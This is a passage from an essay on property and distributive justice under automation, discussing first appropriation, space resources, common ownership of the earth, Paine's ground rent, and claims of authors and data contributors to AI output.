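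Narveson's test even counts against Ada. Her neighbors were gathering all over the valley when she put up the fence, so she interfered with them, and only children born after that would have no complaint. Rothbard's theory has a similar problem, because if people who fish a stretch of sea acquire title to it, people who gather in a valley should too. Widerquist makes this point about real history, arguing that indigenous peoples used almost all of the world as a commons long before governments privatized it by force, so they came first.

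Edward Feser's argument, which Vallentyne quotes in full, would cover every kind of taking:

1. Taking a thing is unjust only if it wrongs somebody.
2. It wrongs somebody only if that person already had a right to the thing.
3. Nobody has a right to an unowned thing.
4. So nobody can take an unowned thing unjustly.

The argument doesn't depend on labor, discovery or need. It would apply equally to a machine that took things for its owner, and it puts no limit on how much the machine could take.

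Vallentyne agrees that natural resources start out unowned but rejects Feser's conclusion. Suppose a man waters a wild apple tree and leaves, and a woman then picks some apples. If he comes back and drives her off by force, he wrongs her unless he owns the tree. She had no right to the tree, but she did have a right not to be attacked for picking from it, so premise 2 is false. Calling the tree unowned means only that nobody has a claim to it yet. It doesn't settle whether someone can gain a claim just by watering it or must also leave enough for other people. Widerquist adds that the sea and the atmosphere are also unowned, yet people aren't free to claim them as property.

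Feser himself later defended a natural right to property that he thought too weak to support laissez-faire libertarianism.

### Duties that nobody agreed to

When Ada fences her 900 acres, 99 people who could walk there the day before acquire a duty to stay out. According to an objection that goes back to Samuel Pufendorf in the seventeenth century, no one can do this to an equal. Kant made a version of it, and so did the philosopher Allan Gibbard. It runs as follows:

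1. If someone owns a thing, everyone else has a duty to leave it alone.
2. Someone who appropriates an unowned thing becomes its owner without asking anyone.
3. So that person gives everyone else a new duty without their consent.
4. Nobody has the authority to give new duties to their equals without their consent.
5. So nobody can come to own a thing just by appropriating it.

Ada can't answer this objection by paying her neighbors, because it concerns her authority over them. Gibbard concludes that, on strict libertarian principles, people can lose their liberty to use the land only by agreeing to give it up. Kant thought ownership could be fully rightful only under a shared system of law. The objection is especially awkward for followers of Locke, because they hold that governments may not rule people without their consent.

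Defenders of appropriation reply that people impose duties on one another all the time. If I pick up a loose apple, you acquire a duty not to snatch it from my hand. Van der Vossen's *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation* gives the example of a man who used to shave his head but lets his hair grow, which gives other people a duty not to touch it without his permission. But van der Vossen doesn't think such examples are enough, because nobody can unilaterally give other people a duty to read his papers or meet him for coffee. He argues that growing hair is harmless because everyone already had a duty not to touch the man without permission, and the man has only changed what that duty covers.

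Appropriation could work the same way if people already had a duty to respect each other's ownership of whatever they properly appropriate. Premise 3 would then be false, since the duty to stay off Ada's land would be an old duty applied to a new case. Van der Vossen justifies this prior duty by the interests that ownership serves. People need secure control over things to support themselves and carry out their projects. As Locke saw, they can't wait for everyone to consent. And if ownership required a legitimate state, people in failed states could own nothing.

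This answers the objection well, but it doesn't support an unconditional title. A rule based on everyone's interest in owning things can't let a few people take everything. Van der Vossen therefore keeps a version of "enough, and as good" and says that owners may not shut others out of property altogether. Ada might pass the second test, because her neighbors could still claim about an acre each, and van der Vossen leaves open how much people must be able to get. He suggests that where nothing is left to appropriate, it may be enough that people can acquire property through exchange or labor. But if nobody will pay for human work, people who own nothing can't acquire property in either way.

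### Unclaimed land in space

The Moon is a better test of first appropriation than the valley, because nobody is already using it and machines could occupy it very quickly. Suppose that one machine can work a square kilometer of lunar ground and that each machine makes one copy of itself a year. Within 26 years, there would be enough machines to work the Moon's entire surface of 38 million square kilometers. If a rival sent up an identical machine five years after the first, it would have one machine for every 32 of the leader's and would end up with about 3 percent of the surface. Under Rothbard's rule, the five-year head start would give the leader permanent ownership of the other 97 percent.

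The Moon is also a small part of what is available. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that some materials that are scarce on Earth are far more abundant in asteroids and on other planets. They calculate that the Sun gives off more energy in a minute than it would take to send a one-kilogram probe toward each of 10 billion galaxies at 99 percent of the speed of light. The probes would need to carry only information and enough machinery to start building, not people.

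Current law forbids at least part of this. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article VI makes countries responsible for what their companies do there. All spacefaring countries have joined the treaty, as O'Brien notes in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, but they disagree about who owns a mineral once someone has dug it out of the ground. A US law of 2015 allows American citizens and companies to own, use and sell what they extract. Japan and Luxembourg have passed similar laws. Countries that sign the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for NASA's Moon program, affirm that extracting resources does not in itself amount to national appropriation. The accords also provide for "safety zones" around operations.

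Under the American reading of the treaty, a company owns its equipment and may be entitled to protection from interference with it, but doesn't own the ground underneath. The Space Review's *Space mining* contrasts this with Norway and Austria, which have pointed to the international rules for the deep seabed as a model. Those rules treat seabed minerals as the common heritage of mankind, and countries are supposed to share the benefits. A UN working group has been studying the legal questions since 2021.

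Owning the ice but not the crater is a bit like having the right to take timber from someone else's forest. The distinction makes sense when a few drills are working in a large crater, but it would make little practical difference if one company's machines covered the Moon, because nobody else could land without interfering with them. O'Brien argues that even a safety zone violates the treaty, since keeping others out is appropriation whatever its purpose. Under Rothbard's principles, a company could not claim a zone much wider than the area it was working. He condemned governments that gave an oil company exclusive rights over a vast area before it had drilled there, because they would have to use force against anyone who came to drill the unused parts.

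### Whether trade would undo the first claims

The philosopher William MacAskill worries that space resources will go by "seizers keepers", whatever the treaty requires. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he says it is reasonably likely that the first country or company to grab them will hold on to them indefinitely. A group with a temporary lead in technology could then become permanently richer and stronger than everyone else, perhaps without any military action. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that it might do so without making anyone else worse off in absolute terms. In that case, it would satisfy even Nozick's proviso. They also think a settled star system may be easier to defend than to attack, so the first division could last indefinitely.

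MacAskill would like to delay the large claims to space resources, for example through an agreement that takes effect once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. He doesn't claim to know how the resources should be divided.

Goldstein and Salib reply in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) that the first division need not be permanent. They compare MacAskill's worry to Marx's prediction that early industrial fortunes would harden into an oligarchy. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. In their view, trade moves resources to the people who can make the most valuable use of them, whoever had them first, and an owner who hoards gives everyone else a reason to invent substitutes. They are also skeptical of common ownership, which they say weakens the incentive to put a resource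 to good use, and of giving everyone a tiny share, since a buyer would have to bargain with all of them. They think clear, individual, medium-sized claims tend to work best, even if people get them by being first.

Trade can correct a wasteful division of resources without correcting an unfair one. It may well put an asteroid in the hands of a better miner, but the first owner then has the money and is no poorer for having sold. If Ada sold her 900 acres to the best farmer, the land might yield more, but her neighbors would have no more than before. Standard Oil is also a doubtful example, because the US government broke it up in 1911. Goldstein and Salib mention the breakup themselves, and they support taxing the rich to help the poor, so they aren't defending the complete title that Rothbard wanted.

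Their case for medium-sized claims is stronger, but a rule of first appropriation doesn't produce claims of any particular size. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, American settlers could claim no more than 160 acres each because Congress had set that maximum. Keeping claims in space medium-sized when machines can copy themselves would also require a legal limit.

The hardest case for the reply is owners who want as many resources as possible, value each additional one as much as the first, and don't mind waiting. Goldstein and Salib discuss this case, which comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse. Suppose one such owner has 90 asteroids and another has 10, and each asteroid yields 1 unit of computing power, which both want to maximize. Neither will give up an asteroid for less than another asteroid, so trading asteroids leaves the division at 90 to 10.

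Goldstein and Salib answer that these owners can still gain from specialization and invention. One civilization might study propulsion while another studies how to turn matter into computers. Both would benefit, because every year of delay puts more of the universe permanently out of reach. In the example, if the smaller owner invents a process that gets 1.2 units from each asteroid, the larger owner could use it to make its usual 90 units from 75 asteroids. The larger owner would then trade up to 15 asteroids for the process. If it traded all 15, the division would become 75 and 25.

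Trade can shift resources even between owners who want everything, but only if the smaller owner has something that the larger one can't soon produce itself. If the larger owner's machines would invent the same process within a month, it would pay only for getting the process a month sooner. It also has nine times as many asteroids to use for research, so it will probably make most of the discoveries first. Goldstein and Salib point out that comparative advantage allows trade even between civilizations with very different abilities. But as with the meals and designs, the weaker side may not earn enough from trade to live on.

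The threat of substitutes is weaker here as well. An oil company that holds out for a high price encourages its customers to find another fuel, but there is no substitute for matter and energy in general. And an owner who wants to keep them, rather than sell them at a high price, has no customers to lose.

Most people don't have such boundless wants. Someone with a thousand asteroids would have little use for another and might sell it cheaply or give it away. But first appropriation rewards speed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a race for newly valuable resources could reward whoever is most willing to grab them. The people who end up with the most may therefore be the least willing to part with any of it.

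## Common and joint ownership of the natural world

Rothbard and Feser assume that Ada's valley belonged to nobody before she fenced it. If it already belonged to everyone, being first would not be enough to make it hers. In the seventeenth century, while European powers were dividing up other continents, Grotius, Pufendorf and Locke started from the biblical idea that God gave the earth to humanity, but they disagreed about what people could take from it.

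Risse (2013), in *The Human Right to Water and Common Ownership of the Earth*, gives a secular version of the argument. Everyone needs natural resources and a place to be in order to do anything. No human effort created these things, and it matters morally whether people can meet their basic needs. Risse concludes that all human beings, wherever and whenever they are born, have a symmetrical claim to what nature provides.

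Because nobody made the land, nobody can claim it as its maker. But it might belong to no one rather than to everyone, so Risse's argument for common ownership depends mainly on need. Abizadeh (2013), in *A Critique of the “Common Ownership of the Earth” Thesis*, doubts that need can establish ownership either. Owners can normally keep people out and collect rent, whereas Risse's premises support only a right to use what one needs. Someone who thinks the land began unowned could accept that right as a limit on every property system. Abizadeh seems correct, so the 99 in the valley need a further argument before they can claim a share of Ada's output or a say in what her machines do.

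### Common, joint and public ownership

Risse uses Boston Common, where people once grazed cattle, to distinguish common from joint ownership. If they owned it in common, anyone could bring a cow, within limits that protected the grass and the other users. If they owned it jointly, each use needed a decision that satisfied every co-owner. Today the city owns the Common and officials run it.

Citizens cannot help themselves to a state oil company's oil, even though politicians often say the company belongs to the people. A government that holds title to land can keep people out, lease the land to one person, or sell it and spend the money on a war. A public fund that held the land could pay everyone a dividend, but a later government could change the fund's rules.

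Common ownership, by contrast, gives people a claim against their own government. If officials seized Ada's machines and let her neighbors go hungry, they would violate the neighbors' claim, just as Ada would if she kept the machines and let them go hungry.

### Able and Infirm

In *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality*, Cohen (1986) tests joint ownership on two imaginary people, Able, who can grow food, and Infirm, who can produce nothing. Each owns himself, but they own everything else jointly, so neither may use the land without the other's consent. Both are rational and self-interested. If they can't agree, nothing grows and both starve. Able can't wait for Infirm to die first, because Cohen assumes Able would starve at least as soon.

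Suppose Able can grow 20 units more than the two of them need to survive. Cohen argues that talent by itself gives Able no advantage in dividing this surplus, even though he supplies the skill and the work while Infirm supplies only permission. If two people want something that costs $101, and one has $100 and the other has $1, the richer one can't insist on a larger share, because they can't buy it without the other's dollar.

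A simple model of bargaining gives both sides the same gain over having no deal. Let *x* be the number of units Able receives, and suppose he dislikes the work as much as he would dislike losing *c* units. Then

$$x - c = 20 - x, \quad\text{so}\quad x = 10 + \tfrac{c}{2}$$

If *c* is 4, Able gets 12 units and Infirm gets 8. After allowing for Able's work, both are 8 units better off. Able's extra 4 units compensate him for his effort, and he gets nothing for his skill.

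The standard objection is that Able now owns himself only formally. He can't plant a row of potatoes without Infirm's permission, so his right to use his own powers is of little use to him. Cohen accepts this and turns it against Nozick. A worker with no property can't produce anything without an owner's permission either, yet Nozick counts that worker as a free self-owner. If formal self-ownership is enough for the worker, it is enough for Able, and if Able is entitled to more, so is the worker. The comparison is more awkward for Nozick when nobody will buy the worker's labor, because the worker then has nothing to bargain with, while Able still has a veto.

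If a machine grows the 20 units, *c* is zero and each man gets 10. Able can no longer complain that Infirm is living off his work, because Able does none. But he still can't plant his own potatoes without Infirm's permission, so automation removes only the part of the objection about who gets the product.

In the valley, joint ownership gives each of the 100 people a veto over the use of the land. If they all agree to let the machines run, the valley yields 90,099 units a year. If nobody may gather without everyone's consent, each person gets nothing when the talks fail, and bargaining from these equal positions gives each about 901 units. The result is the same if people may gather freely and need consent only for fences, because each would have 10 units without a deal and an equal share of the gain adds about 891.

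Ada's title to the machines doesn't increase her share, because the machines are useless without land. Cohen provisionally reaches a similar but more general conclusion, that if joint ownership of the world is real, it determines who gets what and leaves people with other rights in name only. Ada would have done better to bargain before she built the machines, since afterward the others need not pay her for work she has already done.

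The 901-unit share also depends on everyone being equally patient. Suppose one neighbor refuses to sign until he gets 10,000 units. The other 99 people would still have about 809 each if they gave in, far more than they could gather, so the threat might work. Other neighbors could then make the same threat.

Abizadeh points out that joint ownership need not require unanimity. The owners could decide by majority, perhaps with protected rights of individual use. This would prevent the stubborn neighbor from blocking a decision, but it would also remove the veto that made everyone's bargaining position equal. A majority of 51 could vote themselves about 1,767 units each and leave the other 49 with nothing, so equal shares would need separate protection.

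Requiring consent for every use is hardest to defend. Vallentyne points out in *Left-Libertarian Theories of Justice* that people can't stand anywhere, eat an apple or breathe without using some natural resource. He describes a milder form of joint ownership in which nature is like a park bench. Anyone may sit on an unoccupied bench, but nobody may reserve it after leaving unless the others agree. Under this rule, Able could plant his potatoes and Ada's neighbors could gather, but Ada would still need everyone's consent for her fence.

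Vallentyne thinks even the milder form is too demanding, because consulting everyone is almost always impossible or very expensive. He also doubts that consent is necessary when the person who takes a resource pays the others properly for it. Electronic voting might make it cheap to consult billions of people, but it would not secure their agreement.

### A right to meet basic needs

Risse prefers common ownership, which he develops from Grotius. In 1625, Grotius compared the world to a theater where the seats are open to everyone, but a person who has sat down may keep their place. Private property later gave people much more lasting claims. Grotius held that in extreme need the old right to use things revives, so a starving person who takes bread is not a thief. *Two Ways of Theorizing ‘Collective Ownership of the Earth’* (2018) argues that Grotius and Risse nevertheless use the idea in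 rival ways. Risse uses it as a standard of justice that limits which property systems people must accept.

Under Risse's standard, all co-owners should have an equal opportunity to satisfy their basic needs, as far as this depends on resources humanity owns collectively, but no one is entitled to an equal share of those resources. Rothbard mocked collective ownership by asking whether a newborn in Pakistan has a claim to a field that a man named Smith has just cleared in Iowa. Risse replies that the baby's claim to resources is as good as Smith's but isn't a claim to that field. For the same reason, people in a country without oil have no special claim to another country's oil.

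If a person in the valley needs 5 units a year, each of the 99 is 4 short, and Ada owes 396 units in all. That is about 0.4 percent of what her machines produce and less than half of what she would owe under Nozick's proviso. It seems strange that a theory on which everyone owns the earth should ask less of her than Nozick does. The reason is that the valley has plenty of land for each person. In a more crowded valley, gathering on open land would yield less per person, while each person's needs would stay the same. If the unfenced tenth yields about 100 units however many people gather there, the totals are roughly these:

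| People in the valley | Ada owes under Nozick's proviso | Ada owes if everyone must have 5 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 891 | 396 |
| 200 | 895 | 895 |
| 1,000 | 899 | 4,895 |

The real world is more like the last row, so Risse's guarantee would usually protect people better than Nozick's proviso.

Ada could also meet the guarantee with land. Her neighbors get about 1 unit an acre by hand, so she would have to open nearly 400 more acres. Paying the 396 units would take only what her machines produce on about four acres. *On Collective Ownership of the Earth* (2014), an essay on Risse's book *On Global Justice*, explains that he allows either method, since property rules must let people use the earth to meet their needs or give them some other way to meet them. Ada would choose to pay, and her neighbors would then depend on her payments.

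On a fair reading, Risse requires more than this. He argues that people are not secure if the powerful only happen to leave them enough, so rules must bind the powerful in advance. From this he derives freedom of expression, accountable government and fair trials, as well as food and housing. He is writing mainly about states, but he extends the basic guarantees to other powerful organizations, and the owner of nearly everything in the valley has comparable power. Ada's payment of 396 units would not satisfy him if she could stop it at will.

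Risse also supports rights to education and to take part in the labor market. Most people in a modern state can't live off the land, and he treats education as a substitute for access to it. But education is a poor substitute if employers don't want educated people, and a right not to be shut out of the labor market helps little if nobody is hiring. The reasoning behind these rights would then support a right to an income or to access to productive resources instead.

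Automation would also weaken his reason for leaving out a general right to health care, which is that health care depends more on human services and ingenuity than on natural resources. An automated clinic would still depend on its designers' ingenuity, but its daily work would depend largely on machines, energy and materials.

The extent of basic needs is also unclear. Risse includes physical health and the mental ability to choose and deliberate. The 2014 essay suggests that needs may rise with a society's development, and Risse says people should have enough safe water to be active members of society. If taking part in the society of a rich valley required 50 units a year, Ada would owe 4,851 units, or about 5 percent of her output.

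Risse also does not think that common ownership is the whole of justice. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *On Global Justice* explains that further standards can apply among people who share a state. If Ada and her neighbors have a common government, they may owe each other more than a guarantee that their basic needs will be met. The review also mentions an earlier critic who claimed that Risse's account would leave the world much as it is.

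That criticism doesn't account for Risse's rule for immigration. He thinks a country whose land and resources are worth more per person than the world average should admit more people or give up some territory. If Ada's 900 acres were a country, she would be its only resident, in a valley where the average is 10 acres a person. She could comply with the rule by admitting 89 of her neighbors. Risse doesn't apply the rule to private estates, and admission alone wouldn't give anyone a share of what the machines make. But it would end Ada's exclusive control of the land.

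The most important limit on Ada's claim is her own need. The 2014 essay explains that, in Risse's view, people have a natural duty to respect someone's hold on resources only as far as that person needs them. If Ada fences off more, others are free to take it, though she is also free to defend it. At 100 units an acre, she can meet her own needs from a twentieth of an acre. Her claim to the rest has to come from a property system that people have set up, and that system is legitimate only if it meets everyone's needs. Giving up 396 units therefore does not by itself entitle her to the other 89,604.

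Risse thinks that even joint owners who had to agree on basic rules would settle for everyone's right to meet their needs. Abizadeh argues that they would want more, because each could veto the rules and has the same status as an owner, and so would have reason to reject a rule that left nearly everything to one person. This seems right if joint ownership is the correct starting point, but Risse's premises don't establish that it is. They justify guaranteeing basic needs but don't show how people should divide the surplus, which is nearly everything when machines are so productive.

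### Paine's ground rent

In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, Thomas Paine argues that landowners owe everyone else a regular payment. People did not make the earth, he says, and "neither did the Creator of the earth open a land-office". A farmer owns the improvement from cultivation, but not the land itself. Since nobody can separate the two, the farmer keeps the field and owes the community a *ground rent* for the land.

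Paine wanted a national fund to pay everyone £15 at age 21, as partial compensation for their lost inheritance, and £10 a year from age 50. Rich people would receive the money too, because it was "not charity but a right".

Paine worked out the cost for England. The government had estimated the country's total property at £1.3 billion, and he assumed that about a thirtieth of this, or £43.3 million, passed to new owners by death each year. The fund would take a tenth of what went to direct heirs and, on average, a fifth of the rest, which came to about £5.67 million. Pensions for 400,000 people would cost £4 million. Paine assumed that a tenth of the people turning 21 would decline their grants, and grants to the other 90,000 would cost £1.35 million. The remaining £317,000 or so would support younger people who were blind or disabled.

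This is an inheritance tax, although Paine defends it as rent. It also covers personal property, which he justifies separately by arguing that nobody could grow rich without living in society. He chose to collect the tax at death partly so that no living owner would have to give anything up. Under his plan, Ada would keep both her land and her machines, and her neighbors would receive an income but no control over production.

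Paine thought cultivation had increased the land's value tenfold and that nature's part of the property was worth about a tenth. Ada's machines increased it a hundredfold, from 900 units to 90,000. By the same reasoning, nature's part would fall to a hundredth, and her annual rent would be 900 units. Divided equally among all 100 people, that is 9 units each, which brings her neighbors back to the 10 they used to gather. If Paine's tenth applied to her current output instead, the rent would be 9,000 units, or 90 each.

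The smaller figure fits another of Paine's principles, that civilization should leave nobody worse off than if they had been born before it began. But it measures nature's part by what the land yielded before the machines arrived, and the land may be worth far more now that machines can use it. A rent set by what people would bid for the land today could be much higher, and the case for equal shares is based on that rent.

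Automation would also affect Paine's two payments differently. He thought £15 each would let a young couple buy a cow and tools to farm a few acres, but they would now be competing with Ada. The pension holds up better because Paine never assumed that the recipient would work.

### What machines would still need from nature

Natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel. Critics can therefore object that even if everyone owns the earth, that has little to do with most modern wealth. The objection is strongest against a ground rent, which depends on how much of the product comes from nature. It has less force against Risse, since people can starve without something that makes up a small share of total income. It also doesn't apply to joint ownership, where a veto over a necessary input gives people bargaining power over the whole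 product, as the last dollar did in Cohen's example.

The 5 percent figure could also change, because machines can make more machines but not more land. The earlier formula for capital and labor shows what might happen if natural resources take the place of labor. Suppose machines have replaced all workers, and 95 percent of income goes to the owners of machines and 5 percent to the owners of resources, a ratio of 19 to 1. The number of machines then grows 19-fold while resources stay fixed. If machines are a poor substitute for resources, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, the ratio falls to 1 to 1 and resources earn half of all income. If the elasticity is 2, their share falls to about 1 percent. The outcome therefore depends on how easily machines can substitute for natural resources.

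The Earth receives thousands of times more energy from the Sun than people use, but solar panels need space and materials, and a panel on one roof can't catch the light that falls on another. Some minerals are much scarcer than others. Copper makes up less than 0.01 percent of the Earth's crust, while aluminum makes up about 8 percent and silicon more than a quarter. Better machines could recycle copper, mine poorer ores or use aluminum instead, and any of these would limit what the owner of a copper mine could charge.

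Land is harder to replace. Factories can move to deserts, underground or perhaps into space, but most people will still want to live near other people, and they will need somewhere to grow food unless machines can make it in much less space. Land will therefore stay valuable even if energy and metals become cheap. But high prices can also come from shortages of things people make. If robots are expensive because there are too few chip factories, the factory owners are profiting from a shortage that others can end by building more. Risse's claim covers only what exists without human effort, so it would apply to the factory's site and raw materials but not to most of its profit.

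## Claims based on inherited knowledge and training data

Ada didn't invent metalworking, arithmetic or the wheel, and she couldn't have built her first machine without them. Common ownership of the earth gives her neighbors no claim to this knowledge, because people made it. But most of those people died long ago and left it to no one in particular. Several writers have concluded that it belongs to everybody, and that whoever gets rich by using it owes everybody a share.

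### Whether everyone inherits what earlier people knew

In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a man falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000, when every citizen gets the same income, including those who can't work. He assumes the payments to disabled people are charity. His host argues that nineteenth-century workers inherited the knowledge and machinery that contributed nine-tenths of what they produced, and that disabled people were heirs to it too.

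Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of AI research, made a similar estimate in *UBI and the Flat Tax* (2000). He argued that average incomes in rich and poor countries differ too much for effort to explain the gap. He thought that Americans might claim, on a very generous estimate, to have earned a fifth of their income. They owed the rest to living in a society that had built up an enormous stock of equipment, knowledge and skill. Simon suggested a flat income tax of 70 percent. About half the revenue would pay for government, and the rest would give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year.

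Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly developed the argument in their book *Unjust Deserts* (2008). They drew on the economist Robert Solow, who found in 1957 that American output per hour of work had roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949. Solow attributed an eighth of the increase to additional capital and the rest to technical change, broadly defined. Alperovitz and Daly also pointed out that inventors are often replaceable. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on February 14, 1876, so the world would have had the telephone without Bell.

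The shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. People deserve income in proportion to what they contribute.
2. Most of today's output depends on knowledge that no living person contributed.
3. So no living person deserves most of today's output.
4. Earlier generations left their knowledge to everyone.
5. So everyone owns an equal share of the output that depends on it.

By Bellamy's estimate, Ada could keep 9,000 of her 90,000 units as her own contribution, and the other 81,000 would belong to all 100 people in the valley, 810 each. By Simon's estimate, she could keep 18,000 and each person would get 720.

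These proportions are less reliable than they look. The obvious way to reach a ratio like nine to one is to imagine removing the knowledge and estimate how far output would fall, but this method has the same flaw as Locke's subtraction. Solow avoided that flaw because he was explaining growth, not dividing up the whole product. But he counted all the growth that capital couldn't explain as technical change, and some of that growth came from people who were inventing things during those same forty years.

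The step from "nobody living earned it" to "everybody owns it" is weaker still. If Ada doesn't deserve the output that depends on old knowledge because she didn't contribute the knowledge, her neighbors don't deserve it for the same reason. Their claim has to come from premise 4, which is ambiguous. Parents who leave a house to their children give them a right to keep other people out and charge rent. A mathematician who publishes a proof lets everyone use it but gives nobody a right to charge for it. Most inherited knowledge is like the proof. Ada's neighbors may use arithmetic as freely as she does, but it doesn't follow that they own part of what she builds with it.

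Current Affairs' *The Only Ethical Model for AI is Socialism* makes the same leap about chatbots, arguing that no individual can ethically own something "produced by everyone". Everyone also produced the English language, and no one may own it, but a novelist can own a novel written in it. A chatbot may be more like the language than the novel, but that needs a separate argument, because the number of people who contributed doesn't establish it.

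A defender of Bellamy can retreat to the more modest claim that equal division seems a reasonable place to start when a group receives a windfall that nobody in it did anything to deserve. Nozick would reject even this, since he thought people can be entitled to what they make of advantages they never earned. But anyone who finds equal division fair can accept the modest claim, as long as they see that it now rests on a principle of equality, and that the history of knowledge only removes Ada's objection that she made everything herself.

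Wages used to weaken the argument considerably, because most people received their share of inherited knowledge through them. A barber in Zurich uses much the same scissors as a barber in Dhaka but earns far more, because the people around him are more productive and he could be doing other well-paid work. Owners could therefore say that the public already had its share of old knowledge without owning any of it. If nobody will pay for human work, owners can no longer say this, because only people with machines and land could turn that knowledge into income.

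It is also unclear who the heirs are. Simon's comparison suggests that Americans were lucky to be born in America, yet his tax would pay only people who live there. Algebra and the numerals we write it in came from India and the Middle East. If humanity inherited this knowledge together, most of the money should go abroad.

### What authors can claim

Training data make part of the inheritance much easier to trace. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection and adjusting it whenever it predicts badly. Many of the people who wrote that text are alive, and some have sued the developers.

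In July 2026, a federal court approved a settlement in which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for downloading books from two pirate libraries. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the list of works has 482,460 entries, which comes to about $3,000 per work before legal costs, split among its rights holders. That is four times the most common award in copyright cases. By April, rights holders had claimed 91.3 percent of the works. They give up their claims over past copying but keep any claims about what the models produce, or about anything Anthropic has done since August 25, 2025. Veltman's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B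 Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) reports that some authors think the money is small compensation for a continuing threat to their living.

The settlement doesn't pay authors for what their books added to the model. According to AP (2026), the judge who first handled the case had ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate sites. On that reasoning, a company that bought one copy of each book would owe the authors nothing beyond the price of the copy.

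Other courts may disagree. US law allows some copying without permission as *fair use*, and the first appeals court to consider whether AI training can qualify ruled against the developer. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* explains that the developer, a startup called Ross Intelligence, had used material derived from a legal publisher's case summaries to build a search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed the case was not about generative AI.

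The most closely watched case, which combines suits by *The New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft, was still awaiting a fair-use ruling in November 2026. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the companies say their models learn from the works instead of reproducing them, while the publishers say the companies copied without a license to build competing products. The US government has sided with the companies.

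Even a complete victory for the authors would leave most contributors with nothing. The Anthropic settlement covered only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. It excludes a programmer who spent ten years answering strangers' questions on a forum, though she may have contributed more to the models than most novelists did.

Authors may not have a natural right to payment either. Błaszczyk argues in *Lockean Intellectual Property Refuted* that Locke's case for private property depends on scarcity. Ideas aren't naturally scarce. Copyright laws can make them so, but Locke's property rights are supposed to hold without a government. If this is right, it also weakens developers' claims. A trained model is a long list of numbers that anyone with a copy could run, so a company's exclusive right to it is as artificial as a writer's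 right to a book.

### Paying everyone who contributed

In *Radical Markets* (2018), the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl argue that we should treat data as the product of labor and pay the people who supply it. Their argument applies better to the programmer on the forum than to someone whose phone records where she walks, since carrying a phone takes no extra effort.

Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, thinks licensing could work for artists such as Greg Rutkowski, whose fantasy pictures image generators often imitated, but doubts that it could work for everybody. One person's data are worth almost nothing until someone combines them with other people's, and most users of services that help people sell their data earn only $5 to $15 a month. Many contributors also agreed to a website's terms long before most people had heard of training data. When Stack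 Overflow, a forum for programmers, sold AI companies access to its users' answers, it defended the sale by citing its terms.

The valley example shows why individual payments are so small. Suppose, leaving the land aside, that Ada's machines learned to gather by watching her neighbors, and that they needed to watch any 50 of the 99. If any one neighbor had stayed at home, the machines would have learned just as well from the others, so each neighbor's marginal contribution is zero. A rule that pays people by marginal contribution therefore gives the neighbors nothing, although without them as a group there would be no output. Ada's marginal contribution is the full 90,000 units, because without her there would be no machines.

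The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different measure in 1953. Imagine that contributors arrive one at a time, and credit each with whatever their arrival adds to the output. A contributor's *Shapley value* is the average of this credit over every possible order of arrival. In the valley, nothing happens until Ada and 50 neighbors are present, and whoever completes the set gets credit for all 90,000 units. Ada completes it whenever at least 50 neighbors are ahead of her. She is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places, and this happens in places 51 to 100, so her Shapley value is half the output. If the machines need to watch *m* neighbors,

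$$\text{Ada's share} = \frac{100-m}{100}$$

and the 99 divide the rest equally.

| Neighbors the machines must watch | Each neighbor's marginal contribution | Ada's Shapley value | Each neighbor's Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any 10 | 0 | 81,000 | 91 |
| Any 50 | 0 | 45,000 | 455 |
| All 99 | 90,000 | 900 | 900 |

Each person's marginal contribution jumps from zero to the entire output in the last row, where it would be impossible to give all 100 people what they were owed. The Shapley values always add up to 90,000. They also depend on how much of the data a developer could have done without, which we can investigate.

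Still, the Shapley value is not a neutral measure of what people are owed, because someone must first decide who counts as a single contributor. If the 99 formed a union that gave or refused permission as a group, there would be only two parties, and each would complete the set half the time. The union would get 45,000 units in every row. Each neighbor's payment would be five times as large if the machines needed only 10 examples, but would fall by nearly half if they needed all 99. A developer could likewise count as one company or as a thousand engineers. Contributing also isn't enough to earn a share, since the van in Ellerman's robbery example contributed and is not owed any of the loot.

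Calculating exact values for a real model is also impractical, because it would require training a separate model on every combination of contributions, and 30 contributors already have more than a billion combinations. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, who suggested using Shapley values for training data in *Data Shapley* (2019), estimate them by sampling instead. The payments would be small in any case. If a model earned $10 billion a year and half of that belonged to a billion people, each would get $5.

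Because individuals have little bargaining power, Posner and Weyl propose a data union, which could threaten to withhold everyone's data at once. That would give contributors something like the veto that joint owners have over land. But the threat works only for data that developers still need to collect, and they already have copies of old forum posts.

### Whether AI companies are enclosing a commons

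Furendal treats the data as a commons instead of assigning individual shares. AI models draw on all digitized human culture, most of it made by people who are dead or can't be identified. He argues that companies that train models on this material are enclosing something people owned collectively, and that fairness requires the companies to share the gains, much as Paine held that landowners owed a ground rent. Everyone would have a claim, including people who never posted anything. Unlike Davis's claim to saved wages, this one wouldn't depend on the company ever having employed anyone.

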